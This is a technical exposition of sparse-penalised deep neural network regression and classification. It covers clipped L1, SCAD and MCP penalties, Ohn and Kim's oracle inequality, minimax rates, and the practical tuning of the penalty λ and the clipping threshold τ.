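In the one-weight problem with λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.25, the L0 penalty leaves z unchanged when z²/2 exceeds 0.5, which holds for every z above 1. For z = 0.8, z²/2 is 0.32, so the solution is zero. For z = 1.1, z²/2 is 0.605, so the solution is 1.1.

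Clipped L1 gives the same answers. For θ between 0 and 0.25, its slope is 0.5/0.25 = 2. When z is 0.8 or 1.1, moving θ away from zero raises the penalty faster than it lowers the squared error, so zero is the best point there. Above 0.25 the penalty is constant, so the best point is z itself. The choice is again between θ = 0, where the objective is z²/2, and θ = z, where it is 0.5.

| Penalty | z = 0.8 | z = 1.1 | z = 3 |
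|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Clipped L1, SCAD, MCP | 0 | 1.1 | 3 |
| SELO | 0 | 1.04 | 2.99 |
| Transformed L1 | 0 | 1.02 | 2.99 |
| L1, with penalty 0.5 times the size of θ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

SCAD and MCP must give the same solution here as clipped L1 and L0. Both are concave for positive weights and reach λ at τ, so they lie between clipped L1 and L0. All four penalties are equal at the solution, which is either 0 or a value above τ. If the solution is optimal under clipped L1, the lowest of the four, it is therefore also optimal under the other three.

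Clipped L1 matches L0 exactly in this problem as long as τ ≤ √(λ/2), which is 0.5 here. With τ = 1 it gives 0.3, 0.6 and 3, which are the L1 answers for the two small values and the L0 answer for the large one. MCP changes more gradually. *Sparse Regression* (2019) notes that in one dimension it is equivalent to hard thresholding at γ = 1 and to L1 as γ goes to infinity. At γ = 2 and the same height λ = 0.5, which puts τ at about 1.41, it gives 0.19, 0.79 and 3, and the estimate has no jump. At τ = 0.25, γ is only 1/16 and the estimate jumps again. So the settings that make these penalties good substitutes for L0 also remove the continuity that Fan and Li wanted.

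A small τ has a second disadvantage. Under clipped L1, θ = 0 is a local minimum whenever |z| is below λ/τ. For z = 1.1 the best solution is 1.1, but a method that starts at zero and only moves downhill will stay there, because the penalty's slope of 2 exceeds the loss's downward slope of 1.1. Halving τ doubles the penalty's slope. As τ goes to zero, every weight at zero becomes stuck there and the penalty stops shrinking every weight above τ, as with L0. The later discussion of training covers whether gradient methods can work despite this.

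Smoothing doesn't remove the worst-case hardness either. The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers any penalty that is non-decreasing and concave but not linear near zero, including clipped L1, SCAD, MCP and the transformed L1 formula. They also consider linear regression with SCAD, where the loss is summed over n observations of d variables. A solution within about √(n log d) of the minimum is good enough for the known error bound. But guaranteeing a solution within about n^(1/2) d^(1/3), a much looser requirement for large d, is already NP-hard. These results concern the worst possible data, and ordinary data may be much easier. A continuous penalty has a slope near zero that lets an algorithm improve a network step by step, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will reach the best network.

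### Rescaling a ReLU node

L0-like penalties have a further advantage in networks that they don't have in linear regression. A hidden node with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes vρ(w·x + b) to the next layer. Because ρ(cz) = cρ(z) for any c > 0, multiplying w and b by c and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged. A penalty meant to measure the function's complexity should not change either.

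Consider a node with ten incoming weights of 1, no bias and one outgoing weight of 1, and let τ = 0.25.

| Norm | c = 1 | c = 0.316 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| L1 | 11 | 6.3 | 100.1 |
| Clipped L1 | 11 | 11 | 1.4 |

Rescaling never turns a non-zero weight into zero, so L0 is unchanged. The L1 norm varies with the scaling factor c and is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal L1 norms. Training under L1 therefore favours balanced nodes, a preference unrelated to sparsity. Because of rescaling, the shrinkage formula z − λ also does not carry over directly. If a single path through L hidden nodes multiplies its input by m > 0, the smallest possible L1 norm of its L + 1 weights is (L+1)m^(1/(L+1)). This grows more slowly than m but never levels off, so L1 still penalises large effects more than small ones.

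The clipped L1 penalty does not change as long as every weight stays above τ. At c = 0.316, the incoming weights are 0.316 and still count fully. At c = 0.01, each incoming weight adds only 0.04 and the outgoing weight of 100 adds 1, so the penalty is about eight times smaller for the same function. Without some restriction, a dense network could therefore have a penalty as low as a sparse network's.

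The bound B on the size of the weights limits this rescaling. With B = 1 this node can't be rescaled at all, because a weight on one side of it would have to exceed 1. In general, if a path multiplies its input by m, one of its weights can be moved below τ only by making other weights on the path larger. With L hidden nodes on the path, the smallest weight can be no lower than m/B^L, so rescaling can reduce the penalty only on paths with m below τB^L. The theorems make τ so small that such paths have almost no effect on the output, which is one way to explain why the required τ shrinks so quickly with depth.

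### What carries over from linear regression

Fan and Li proved that SCAD has an "oracle property". With a suitable penalty level, some local solution sets the truly zero coefficients to zero with probability tending to one, and estimates the others as well as if we had known which coefficients were nonzero. The theorem does not provide a way to find this solution among the other local solutions.

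Cun-Hui Zhang addressed this by limiting how concave the penalty is. The squared loss curves upwards and the penalty curves downwards, so the objective is convex on every small set of variables if the loss curves more strongly than the penalty there. Among penalties that start with slope μ and are flat beyond γμ, the minimax concave penalty (MCP) has the smallest maximum concavity, 1/γ, which gives it its name. Zhang proved that his algorithm finds the correct variables with high probability if the non-zero coefficients are large enough and the variables are not too strongly correlated in small groups.

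The main result for clipped L1 comes from Tong Zhang (2010), who analysed a procedure that replaces the non-convex problem with a series of convex ones. The first stage is an ordinary lasso. Each later stage removes the penalty on coefficients above τ, keeps it on the rest, and solves again. In the example with slope 2, z = 3 gives 3 − 2 = 1 at the first stage. That is above τ = 0.25, so the second stage removes the penalty and returns 3. For z = 1.1, the first stage gives 0 and the procedure stops there, although the global minimum is at 1.1. Even so, Tong Zhang proved that under suitable conditions, when the target is sparse, the procedure's local solution is better than the lasso's global solution. This is more useful than a theorem about a minimum that cannot be reached, because it applies to a solution a computer can find. The result concerns the error in the coefficients and does not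 by itself show that the procedure finds the right set of non-zero ones.

The proof does not transfer to networks. In linear regression, each stage is a convex problem whose minimum standard software can compute. In a network, even the first stage, with its plain L1 penalty, is non-convex, so the series of stages has no reliable starting point.

The result also compares estimated coefficients with true ones, but a network has no unique true weights. Rescaling a node or swapping two nodes in a layer can change the weights without changing the function. A general smooth f₀ is only a limit of larger and larger sparse networks, and no single one equals it.

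Cun-Hui Zhang's convexity argument also fails, because the concavity of MCP, 2λ/τ², is 16 in the example, while the curvature of the loss is only 1. Clipped L1 is worse, because its slope changes all at once at a single point. The network theorems use much smaller values of τ, which widens the gap further.

Ohn and Kim measure the distance between functions rather than weights, because there are no true weights. They have no similar remedy for the lack of convexity, and their theorem is about the exact minimiser of the penalised loss.

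## What error does a clipped L1 penalty guarantee?

Ohn and Kim's main theorem is an oracle inequality, a bound that compares the fitted network with the one an oracle would choose. The oracle is a hypothetical person who knows f₀ and can pick the network with the best trade-off between distance from f₀ and penalty.

### The oracle inequality

The data follow the regression model Y = f₀(X) + ε from the first section, with any distribution of inputs on the cube. The theorem also requires the following:

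- The noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that E exp(tε) ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ².
- The absolute value of f₀ never exceeds a constant F*.
- The depth L is at most a constant times log n. The width N and the weight limit B ≥ 1 grow no faster than some power of n, and a constant F limits the output.
- λ is of order log⁵ n/n, and τ is so small that −log τ ≥ A log² n for a sufficiently large constant A.

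Write ‖g‖² for the average of g(X)² over new inputs, so that ‖f − f₀‖² is the excess risk of f, and clip(f) for the clipped L1 norm of the weights of f. Averaged over training sets, the sparse-penalised estimator f̂ satisfies

E‖f̂ − f₀‖² ≤ 2 min {‖f − f₀‖² + λ clip(f)} + C log² n/n,

where the minimum is over all networks f in NN(L, N, B, F) and C depends on σ and F*. (The published statement has the larger of the two terms in place of their sum. The proof adds them, and the difference is at most a factor of 2.)

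The clipped norm of a network never exceeds its number of non-zero weights. Let D_S be the distance from f₀ to the nearest network with at most S non-zero weights. Then for every S

E‖f̂ − f₀‖² ≤ 2D_S² + 2λS + C log² n/n.

Schmidt-Hieber's bound for the sparsity-constrained estimator contains the same two errors, but only for the S that the user chose. The clipped L1 bound holds for every S at once, so it holds for the best S even if the user doesn't know which S that is.

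For the line f₀(x) = 6x − 3, three non-zero weights reproduce f₀ exactly if B and F are at least 3. Then D₃ is zero and the bound is 6λ + C log² n/n. Since λ is of order log⁵ n/n, the error falls almost as fast as 1/n, and the remainder C log² n/n is much smaller than 6λ for large n. A single fully counted weight adds λ, so for large n the remainder is the main term only if f₀ is very close to zero everywhere.

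The factor 2 doesn't affect the rate, but it matters when no network in the class is close to f₀, for instance because F is too low. If the smallest excess risk in the class is 0.05, the bound stays above 0.1 however large n is. The theorem bounds the error of f̂ averaged over training sets. It doesn't bound the error for a particular training set or the number of non-zero weights in f̂.

### Why one penalty strength controls networks of every size

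The estimator is chosen from a class of networks in which every weight may be non-zero, so the counting argument for sparse networks does not apply to it directly. The proof has to show that the penalty makes up for this.

Let Δₙ(f) be the empirical risk of f minus that of f₀. For a network fixed in advance, its average is exactly ‖f − f₀‖². Split the error of f̂ into two parts:

‖f̂ − f₀‖² = {‖f̂ − f₀‖² − 2Δₙ(f̂) − 2λ clip(f̂)} + 2{Δₙ(f̂) + λ clip(f̂)}.

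Because f̂ minimises the penalised objective, the second part is at most 2{Δₙ(f) + λ clip(f)} for any other network f in the class. The average of that is 2{‖f − f₀‖² + λ clip(f)}, the main term of the theorem. The first part exceeds a number t only if

‖f̂ − f₀‖² − Δₙ(f̂) > t/2 + ½‖f̂ − f₀‖² + λ clip(f̂).

In other words, the training data would have to make f̂ look better than it is by more than its whole penalty plus half its excess risk. The excess risk term comes from the factor 2. With a factor of 1, that term would disappear and the argument would give only a bound with the slower, square-root rate.

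The remaining steps show that it is unlikely that any network in the class has such a large discrepancy. These steps need a bounded loss, so Ohn and Kim first cut off responses larger than σ√(32 log n). With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the limit is about 17, which normal noise practically never reaches. The cutoff adds an error of order log n/n at most. The proof uses the sub-Gaussian assumption at this step. *Deep learning from strongly mixing observations* (2024) weakens that assumption to allow somewhat heavier tails.

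Next comes a thresholding argument. Set every weight of size τ or less to zero. No weight moves by more than τ, so by the sensitivity bound used earlier for rounding weights, the output moves by at most

τG, where G = (L+1)((N+1)B)^(L+1).

The factor L+1 arises because the proof changes the weights one layer at a time and adds up the effects. Each weight left after thresholding is larger than τ in absolute value, so it adds 1 to the clipped norm. The thresholded network therefore has at most clip(f) non-zero weights.

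This step deals with the tiny non-zero weights that a network can have even when its clipped norm is small. In the earlier network, all 41,601 weights can be non-zero while the clipped norm is only 100, as long as each is no larger than τ/416.

Suppose now that a list of functions comes within δ − τG of every network with at most S non-zero weights. By the triangle inequality, it comes within δ of every network with a clipped norm of at most S. The covering bound for the L0 class carries over with one small change:

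log covering number ≤ 2S(L+1) log((L+1)(N+1)B/(δ − τG)).

If τG is at most δ/2, the bound is only slightly larger than before. For 100 non-zero weights in the example, it rises from about 18,700 to 19,600. The condition on τ ensures that τG is small enough. When L is of order log n and N and B are powers of n, log G is of order log² n, so −log τ must be of the same order to bring τG below 1/n.

There is still no S to put into this bound, because the clipped norm of f̂ depends on the data. Ohn and Kim sort the networks into shells by the size of their penalty. Shell 0 contains the networks with a penalty of at most t, and shell j those with a penalty between 2^(j−1)t and 2^j t. In shell j the clipped norm is at most 2^j t/λ, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order

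(2^j t/λ) × L log n.

As in the argument for finite classes, dividing this by n shows how much the networks in the shell can gain by fitting noise. Squared loss adds a factor of log² n, because losses can differ by as much as log n even after the cut-off and the concentration inequality involves the square of that range. On the other side, a network in shell j pays a penalty of at least 2^(j−1)t. The penalty is larger than the gain if

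λ > constant × L log³ n/n.

This condition does not depend on j or t. A weight gains roughly the same amount by fitting noise in a network with ten non-zero weights as in one with ten thousand, so a λ that exceeds this gain works in every shell. The penalised estimator therefore requires only the right penalty per weight, rather than the right total number of non-zero weights, which the sparsity-constrained estimator requires.

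With L of order log n, the condition requires λ of order log⁴ n/n. The theorem's log⁵ n/n is larger by a factor of log n, which exceeds any constant once n is large enough. A concentration inequality from a textbook by Györfi and colleagues then bounds the probability of failure in shell j. Apart from logarithms, this probability falls exponentially in 2^j nt, so the first few shells dominate the sum. Averaging over t gives the remainder of order log² n/n.

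### From the inequality to a rate

Suppose that approximating f₀ to within ε takes about ε^(-κ) non-zero weights. Ignoring logarithms, the oracle inequality becomes

E‖f̂ − f₀‖² ≤ constant × min over ε of {ε² + λε^(-κ)}.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2ε = κλε^(-κ−1), so the best ε is (κλ/2)^(1/(κ+2)) and the minimum is of order λ^(2/(κ+2)). Since λ is 1/n up to logarithms, the rate is

n^(-2/(κ+2)).

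With κ = d/α, this is the minimax rate for α-smooth functions.

ReLU networks need an extra factor of log n in the number of weights. Ohn and Kim set ε = n^(-1/(κ+2)), which gives the rate multiplied by log⁶ n. Five of the logarithms come from λ and one from the approximation. Minimising the same theorem's bound over ε with the logarithms included replaces log⁶ n with the smaller factor (log n)^(12/(κ+2)), which is log³ n for d = 4 and α = 2. The difference is large at practical sample sizes. Without constants, n^(-1/2) log⁶ n falls below 1 only at about 10²⁰ observations, while n^(-1/2) log³ n does so at about 24 million.

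The estimator is adaptive because κ appears only in the analysis. Whatever α is, the user sets L to a multiple of log n, N to n, and λ and τ as in the theorem. The best number of non-zero weights varies with α, but the same λ works for every α because the minimum in the bound depends on f₀.

As with the sparsity constraint, the user still needs an upper limit on α to choose the depth. Kurisu and colleagues remove this requirement by letting the depth grow like log n raised to a power greater than 1, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. Their bound also includes an explicit factor of F², so the user can let F grow slowly with n without knowing how large f₀ can be.

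### Three kinds of target

Only κ changes from one class of targets to another. The table gives the results for ReLU networks of width n.

| Target | κ | Rate, before log⁶ n | Weight limit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-smooth | d/α | n^(-2α/(2α+d)) | any constant from 1 up |
| Composition-structured | largest tᵢ/αᵢ* | largest n^(-2αᵢ*/(2αᵢ*+tᵢ)) | any constant from 1 up |
| Piecewise smooth | larger of d/α and 2(d−1)/β | slower of n^(-2α/(2α+d)) and n^(-β/(β+d−1)) | of order n |

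These are the minimax rates that the sparsity-constrained estimator attains when the user knows the right S. A larger B does not worsen the rate, so an estimator with B = n works for all three rows, and the user does not even have to know whether f₀ has jumps. Ohn and Kim say that the argument extends to Besov functions but omit the details.

The 2 in 2(d−1)/β appears because the error is squared. If the network misplaces a boundary by ε², its output is off by about the size of the jump on a region of volume about ε², so the root mean squared error is about ε. The boundary therefore has to be accurate to ε² rather than ε, which takes about ε^(-2(d−1)/β) weights. The result for piecewise smooth functions assumes that the inputs have a bounded density, which keeps them from concentrating near the boundary.

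The theorem also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but these need much larger weights. A ReLU node can pass a positive number on unchanged. A sigmoid is nowhere exactly straight, so the network has to use a tiny, almost straight piece of the curve and magnify the result:

x ≈ K(ρ(x/K + t) − ρ(t))/ρ′(t),

with an error of order 1/K. High accuracy thus requires a large K. For α-smooth and piecewise smooth targets Ohn and Kim take B of order n⁴. For composition-structured targets B may have to be larger still, and they prove adaptivity only when the smoothness of every step exceeds some known positive number. They think this is mainly a limitation of the proof.

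### Classification with the logistic loss

Now let the response be a label, Y = 1 or Y = −1, and let η(x) be the probability that Y = 1 at input x. The logistic loss of a network f is log(1 + exp(−Y f(X))), which is the cross-entropy that engineers commonly use to train classifiers. The best possible predictor is

f*(x) = log(η(x)/(1 − η(x))),

and the excess risk of f is its expected logistic loss minus that of f*. Ohn and Kim prove the same oracle inequality with this excess risk in place of the squared distance, a λ of order log³ n/n and a remainder of order log n/n. The loss is bounded when the outputs are, so the proof needs no cut-off, and λ needs two fewer logarithms. If f* is α-smooth, the excess risk is of order n^(-2α/(2α+d)) log⁴ n.

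The theorem requires |f*| to stay below a constant, so η must stay between some η₀ > 0 and 1 − η₀. When the input determines the label, η is 0 or 1 and f* is infinite. The proof also uses the curvature of the loss to show that a small excess risk implies a small difference between predictors, which is automatic for squared loss. The curvature of the logistic loss is 0.25 at an output of 0 but only about 0.01 at 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, so the constants get worse as η₀ gets smaller. The requirement on η excludes many ordinary tasks, such as recognising objects in clear photographs, where the right label is hardly ever in doubt.

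A small excess logistic risk is also not the same as few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues discuss comparison inequalities, which convert the excess risk for a training loss into a bound on the excess misclassification rate. For the logistic loss,

excess misclassification rate ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

An excess logistic risk of 0.01 thus guarantees only that the classifier's error rate is at most 14 percentage points above the lowest possible. With the hinge loss, max(1 − Y f(X), 0), the bound on the error rate needs no square root, but this loss is not strictly convex and the theorem does not cover it. Ohn and Kim expect a similar result to hold for the hinge loss and leave it to future work.

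### How large is "sufficiently large"?

The theorem gives no value for C or A. Its proof works only when n is large enough for the extra logarithm in λ to exceed the constants in the concentration inequality. With σ = 1 and λ = log⁵ n/n, the proof as written requires log n itself to be of order 10¹². Multiplying λ by a large constant lowers this threshold but raises the penalty term in the bound by the same factor.

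These figures mean that the theorem describes how the error scales but gives no usable guarantee for a data set of any realistic size. They are not estimates of the actual error, since they come from a general-purpose inequality and Ohn and Kim don't try to reduce them. More recent results have similar limitations. *A general framework for deep learning* (2025) contains an oracle inequality for a wider range of data and losses, and *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle* (2026) contains one for a loss based on the entropy of the errors. Both inequalities hold only for n above an unspecified n₀, and the second still has a factor of log⁶ n when the noise is Gaussian.

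### The weight limit is essential

Without the limit B, the rescaling described earlier would make the theorem false for ReLU networks. The output of any network g with L − 1 hidden layers can be written as ρ(g) − ρ(−g), which adds a hidden layer of two nodes. If we multiply the weights into each of the L hidden layers by a small number c, scale the biases to match, and change the two output weights from ±1 to ±c^(-L), the function stays the same. But as c goes to zero, every weight except the last two becomes tiny, and the clipped norm falls towards 2 however many weights g has. The penalty on a network that passed through every noisy training point could then be barely more than 2λ, so it would not prevent overfitting.

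Limiting the weights to size B prevents this, because c^(-L) then cannot exceed B. With B = n and L = log n, the rescaling can shrink all the layers by at most a factor of e. It can shrink a single layer by a factor of n, but the theorem's τ is smaller than any power of 1/n, so ordinary weights stay above τ and still count fully.

B also affects τ, since G contains B^(L+1). In the network with five hidden layers, a tenfold increase in B requires a τ a million times smaller. Ohn and Kim recommend a large B because it does not increase computing time. The training procedure they describe does not enforce this limit, so the theorem applies to a network trained this way only if its weights happen to stay within B.

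### What if training does not find the minimum?

The inequality holds for a network that minimises the penalised objective exactly. Ohn and Kim themselves call finding this minimum "almost impossible". A theorem by Kurisu and colleagues allows for imperfect training. Their setting is time series, with independent data as a special case, and the penalty may be any that satisfies their two conditions. Let Ψ be the average amount by which the penalised objective of the trained network f̂ exceeds the lowest value in the class. Then

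excess risk of f̂ ≤ 6Ψ + 6 min {‖f − f₀‖² + penalty(f)} + C F² (1 + log n)/n.

This holds for any f̂ in the class, however the user obtained it. The factor is 6 because the proof first bounds the error on new inputs by three times the error at the training inputs, plus a share of the penalty, and then bounds these by twice the trade-off. The theorem needs a slightly smaller λ than Ohn and Kim's, which reduces the power of log n in the rates.

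The bound separates the statistical error from the optimisation error Ψ, but Kurisu and colleagues do not bound Ψ for any training method. To preserve the minimax rate, Ψ has to fall at that rate too. For d = 4, α = 2 and n = 10,000, it would have to be about 0.01, in an objective to which the noise alone contributes σ². The theorem remains true if training fails completely, but it is then of little use. In the example of the line 6x − 3, a network whose weights are all zero has a Ψ of about 3 when λ is small. The bound is then above 18, while the actual excess risk is 3.

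We cannot measure Ψ directly, because that would require knowing the minimum that training failed to find. A large Ψ also does not necessarily mean a large error. For example, thousands of weights leading into hidden nodes with no outgoing connection increase the penalty, and therefore Ψ, without changing the function. Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound for the sparsity-constrained estimator, which shows that a large training shortfall implies a large error, therefore has no equivalent for Ψ.

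Neither proof needs f̂ to be a global minimum. Both compare f̂ with a single sparse reference network that approximates f₀ well, and they need only that the penalised objective of f̂ is no higher than that of the reference. Any trained network that meets this condition has the same guarantee. Constructing the reference network requires knowing f₀, so one could check the condition in a simulation but not with real data.

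## How should the penalty be tuned as the sample grows?

Fitting noise with one weight can reduce the training loss by about 1/n times a few logarithms, so λ has to shrink a little more slowly than 1/n. If λ shrinks much more slowly, the penalty also removes useful weights. For d = 4 and α = 2, the oracle inequality gives an error of order √λ. This is the minimax rate n^(-1/2), up to logarithms, when λ is 1/n times logarithms, but the slower rate n^(-1/4) when λ is 1/√n.

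### What the theorems prescribe

The published theorems agree on 1/n and differ in the logarithms. The table assumes a depth of order log n and leaves out constants.

| Theorem | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ohn and Kim | squared | log⁵ n/n |
| Ohn and Kim | logistic | log³ n/n |
| Kurisu and colleagues | squared | F² logᵏ n/n, for any k > 4 |
| *A general framework for deep learning* | Lipschitz | logᵏ φ/φ, for any k > 2 |

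Ohn and Kim's last logarithmic factor eventually exceeds every constant in the proof. In the last row of the table, any power above 2 has the same effect.

The factor F² in the bound of Kurisu and colleagues, where F is the largest allowed output, accounts for the units of the response. The penalty is added to a squared error, so λ has the units of the response squared. If we measure the response in centimetres instead of metres, the squared error grows by a factor of 10,000, and λ has to grow with it. In Ohn and Kim's formula, the unspecified constant has to include this adjustment.

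In *A general framework for deep learning*, Kengne and Wade replace n by an effective sample size φ, because observations that depend on one another carry less information than independent ones. The effective size is n for independent data and n/log² n for one common kind of time series, in which dependence dies out exponentially fast. At n = 10,000, such a series has an effective size of only 118, which raises λ from 0.078 to 0.92 if k = 3 and the constant is 1. The loss has to be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the change in the prediction.

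### Comparison with AIC and BIC

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) adds log n. If the noise is normal with known variance σ², minus twice the log-likelihood is n/σ² times the empirical risk, plus a constant. On the scale of the empirical risk, the penalty per weight is therefore

- AIC: λ = 2σ²/n
- BIC: λ = σ² log n/n

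For the logistic loss the same calculation gives 1/n and log n/(2n). The next table sets σ and the constants in the theorems to 1.

| n | AIC | BIC | log³ n/n | log⁵ n/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0069 | 0.33 | 15.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.078 | 6.6 |
| 1 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0026 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 |

The values in the last column are far too large for ordinary samples. In the example of the line 6x − 3, the three useful weights are worth keeping only if λ is below 1, and log⁵ n/n falls below 1 at about 330,000 observations. With 1,000 or 10,000 observations, the best network under this penalty is the zero network, even though the target is a steep straight line.

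This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the order of λ but not the constant. A λ of 0.001 log⁵ n/n has the same order and is only 0.016 at n = 1,000. But a smaller constant also raises the sample size at which the proof starts to apply, which was already enormous with a constant of 1. Users therefore can't use the theorem to choose λ for a given data set. At most, they can use it to decide how to change a λ that already works when more data arrive. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 observations divides log⁵ n/n by 3.3, log³ n/n by 5.1, the BIC penalty by 8 and the AIC penalty by 10.

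The BIC penalty is large enough for the spiky network from the first section, though this only partly answers whether it is enough for networks in general. To rule out every spike in that example, λ has to exceed 2 log n/(9n). The BIC penalty is 4.5 times the required amount at every n. The AIC penalty exceeds the required amount only while log n is below 9, which means up to about 8,100 observations.

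Deep networks may be able to fit more noise with each non-zero weight, because one weight can affect many parts of the function. The covering bound allows for this. In the network with five hidden layers of 100 nodes, each non-zero weight adds about 187 to the logarithm of the covering number at n = 10,000, compared with a BIC penalty of log n = 9.2 on the same scale. But this bound is only an upper limit, and Ohn and Kim prove that a large λ is sufficient without proving that a smaller one fails.

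### The clipping threshold

For the thresholding step of the proof to work, τ has to satisfy

τ (L+1)((N+1)B)^(L+1) ≤ C/n

for some constant C. With n = 1,000, L = 5, N = 100, B = 1 and C = 1, the largest allowed τ is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. In double-precision arithmetic the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a computer that adds τ to 1 cannot represent the result accurately. (It can store τ on its own, since it can represent much smaller numbers near zero.)

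Other settings make τ smaller. Raising B to 10 gives τ = 1.6 × 10⁻²². If the depth L is about log n and the width N equals n, as in the adaptive theorem, then n = 1,000 gives L = 7 and a τ of about 10⁻²⁸. The explicit constant in *A general framework for deep learning* lowers τ by a further factor of 16 for a loss with slope at most 1.

At these values the clipped L1 penalty is practically the same as the L0 penalty, because a trained weight that isn't exactly zero is almost certainly larger than 10⁻¹⁶ in magnitude and so counts fully. The sloped part of the penalty, which was the reason for replacing L0, covers an interval too narrow to guide gradient steps.

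Unlike λ, τ has no best value in the theory, only an upper limit. L0 itself satisfies the conditions of Kurisu and colleagues, and the only reason to choose a larger τ is to make training easier. The upper limit is very conservative, since its derivation treats every layer as enlarging a disturbance by the most that the bound on the weights allows.

In their simulations, Kurisu and colleagues set τ to 10⁻⁹ for networks with three hidden layers of 128 nodes and n = 400. With B = 1 and C = 1, their condition would require a τ of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹², which is about 440 times smaller. The larger value may not do any harm. A user can check by setting all weights with absolute value below τ to zero and measuring how much the predictions change, which is more informative than a worst-case bound.

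### Choosing λ on held-out data

In the theorems, λ and τ are fixed before the data are seen. In practice, users train networks with several values and keep the network that predicts best on held-out data. Ohn and Kim chose both parameters this way in their simulations, with a validation set one fifth the size of the training set.

Their results suggest that the chosen λ was far below the formula's value. The training sets had 100 or 200 observations, and log⁵ n/n is about 21 at both sizes. The networks had 41,601 weights, and the response had a variance of 20, of which 1 was noise. For a linear target and 200 observations, the trained networks kept an average of 20.5% of their weights, or about 8,500. The zero network has an expected loss of about 35 for this target, so a network with 8,500 fully counted weights can have a lower penalised objective only if λ is below about 0.004. This is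 less than half the AIC penalty of 0.01. Validation therefore chose a weaker penalty than AIC, unless many of the surviving weights were below τ or training ended at a network with a higher penalised objective than the zero network.

Kurisu and colleagues chose λ from multiples of S_y log₁₀³ n/n, such as one eighth and one quarter, where S_y reflects the scale of the responses. At n = 400, S_y log₁₀³ n/n is 0.044 S_y, whereas log⁵ n/n with the natural logarithm is 19.3. Part of the difference comes from the base, because the cube of a base-10 logarithm is 12 times smaller than the cube of a natural one.

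λ can be even lower for image classifiers. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings that Louizos and colleagues used in earlier work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the simplest networks, λ was 0.1/n, a tenth of the AIC penalty for the logistic loss. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, that is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, while log³ n/n is 0.022.

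Choosing λ from the data takes the estimator outside the oracle inequality, but the selection step has a guarantee of its own. Suppose the user trains M networks and compares them on m new observations. Given the training data, these are M fixed functions, so the bound for choosing from a finite class applies. With standard normal noise, the average squared error of the chosen network at the held-out inputs is at most

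2 × (error of the best candidate) + 4(3 log M + 1)/m.

With 25 candidates and 2,000 held-out observations, the second term is 0.02. With 40 held-out observations, as in Ohn and Kim's simulations with 200 training observations, it is about 1.1, as large as the noise variance.

Unlike the oracle inequality, this bound holds however badly the networks were trained, but it only compares the chosen network with the other candidates. It therefore gives the minimax rate only if at least one candidate attains that rate. If the candidates are exact minimisers and m is a fixed fraction of n, it is enough that the grid always contains a λ of the right order. A grid that shrinks exactly like 1/n eventually contains no such λ.

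Validation also weakens the penalty's theoretical advantage over a sparsity constraint. A user could try 25 values of S instead of 25 values of λ, and the bound would be the same. With exact minimisers and a suitable grid, the constrained estimator would then also adapt to α. The penalty's remaining advantage is that the penalised problem may be easier to solve.

The bound doesn't cover a network that the user retrains on all the data after choosing the settings. Kurisu and colleagues chose the number of training passes by training on the first half of the data and stopping when the error on the second half had not improved for five passes. They then trained a new network on the full sample for the chosen number of passes. Stopping early also limits how much noise a network fits, so λ is not the only protection against overfitting in such experiments.

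### Raising the penalty during training

The penalty can increase during training. A strong early penalty can remove a weight into a hidden node before training has developed the outgoing weight that would make the incoming weight useful. Gallego-Posada and colleagues describe two gradual methods. Zhu and Gupta start from a trained network and gradually remove weights while further training compensates for their removal. Wang and colleagues mark the smallest weights for removal, then shrink them with a squared penalty that grows stronger over time.

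For a sparse-penalised estimator, a schedule that changes λ during training is part of the optimisation method. The oracle inequality depends only on the final network and its objective at the final λ, so it places no condition on earlier values of λ and gives no reason to prefer one schedule over another.

### Choosing λ to reach a given size

Engineers often know how large a network they can use and want the λ that produces it. *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the ℓ1 Regularization* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for the L1 norm, where the penalty is μ times the sum of the absolute weights. At a local minimum, the derivative of the empirical risk with respect to each weight has size exactly μ if the weight is non-zero and at most μ if it is zero. The derivatives therefore show which weights a given μ can hold at zero.

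They also change when the network is retrained under a different μ, so a single run is not enough to find the right μ. Shen and colleagues use an iterative algorithm that adjusts μ until the network reaches the prescribed sparsity. A second version uses a separate μ for each layer, since one value can suit some layers and not others.

Shen and colleagues derive the L1 penalty from Bayesian statistics, which leads to a different dependence on n. If each weight has a Laplace prior distribution with scale s, the most probable network minimises the sum of squared errors plus (2σ²/s) times the L1 norm. Dividing by n to get the empirical risk gives

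μ = 2σ²/(sn).

With a fixed prior, the penalty thus falls in proportion to 1/n, as under AIC, and has no logarithm to account for the search over many sets of weights. Shen and colleagues also consider leaving the biases unpenalised, because penalising them can cause underfitting.

### Fixing the size and adapting λ

Gallego-Posada and colleagues avoid the search over λ by treating sparsity as a constraint. They build on a method by Louizos and colleagues in which a random gate switches each weight, or each group of weights, on or off. The density is the expected fraction of gates that are on, and it varies smoothly with the gates' parameters. The user sets a target density ε, and training works with the objective

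empirical risk + λ(density − ε).

Each step lowers this objective by changing the weights and gates, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(density − ε)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier starts at zero, so training at first only improves the fit. As long as the network is too dense, λ grows, and eventually the density falls. Because λ multiplies a fraction, each gate in a network with T gates adds λ/T.

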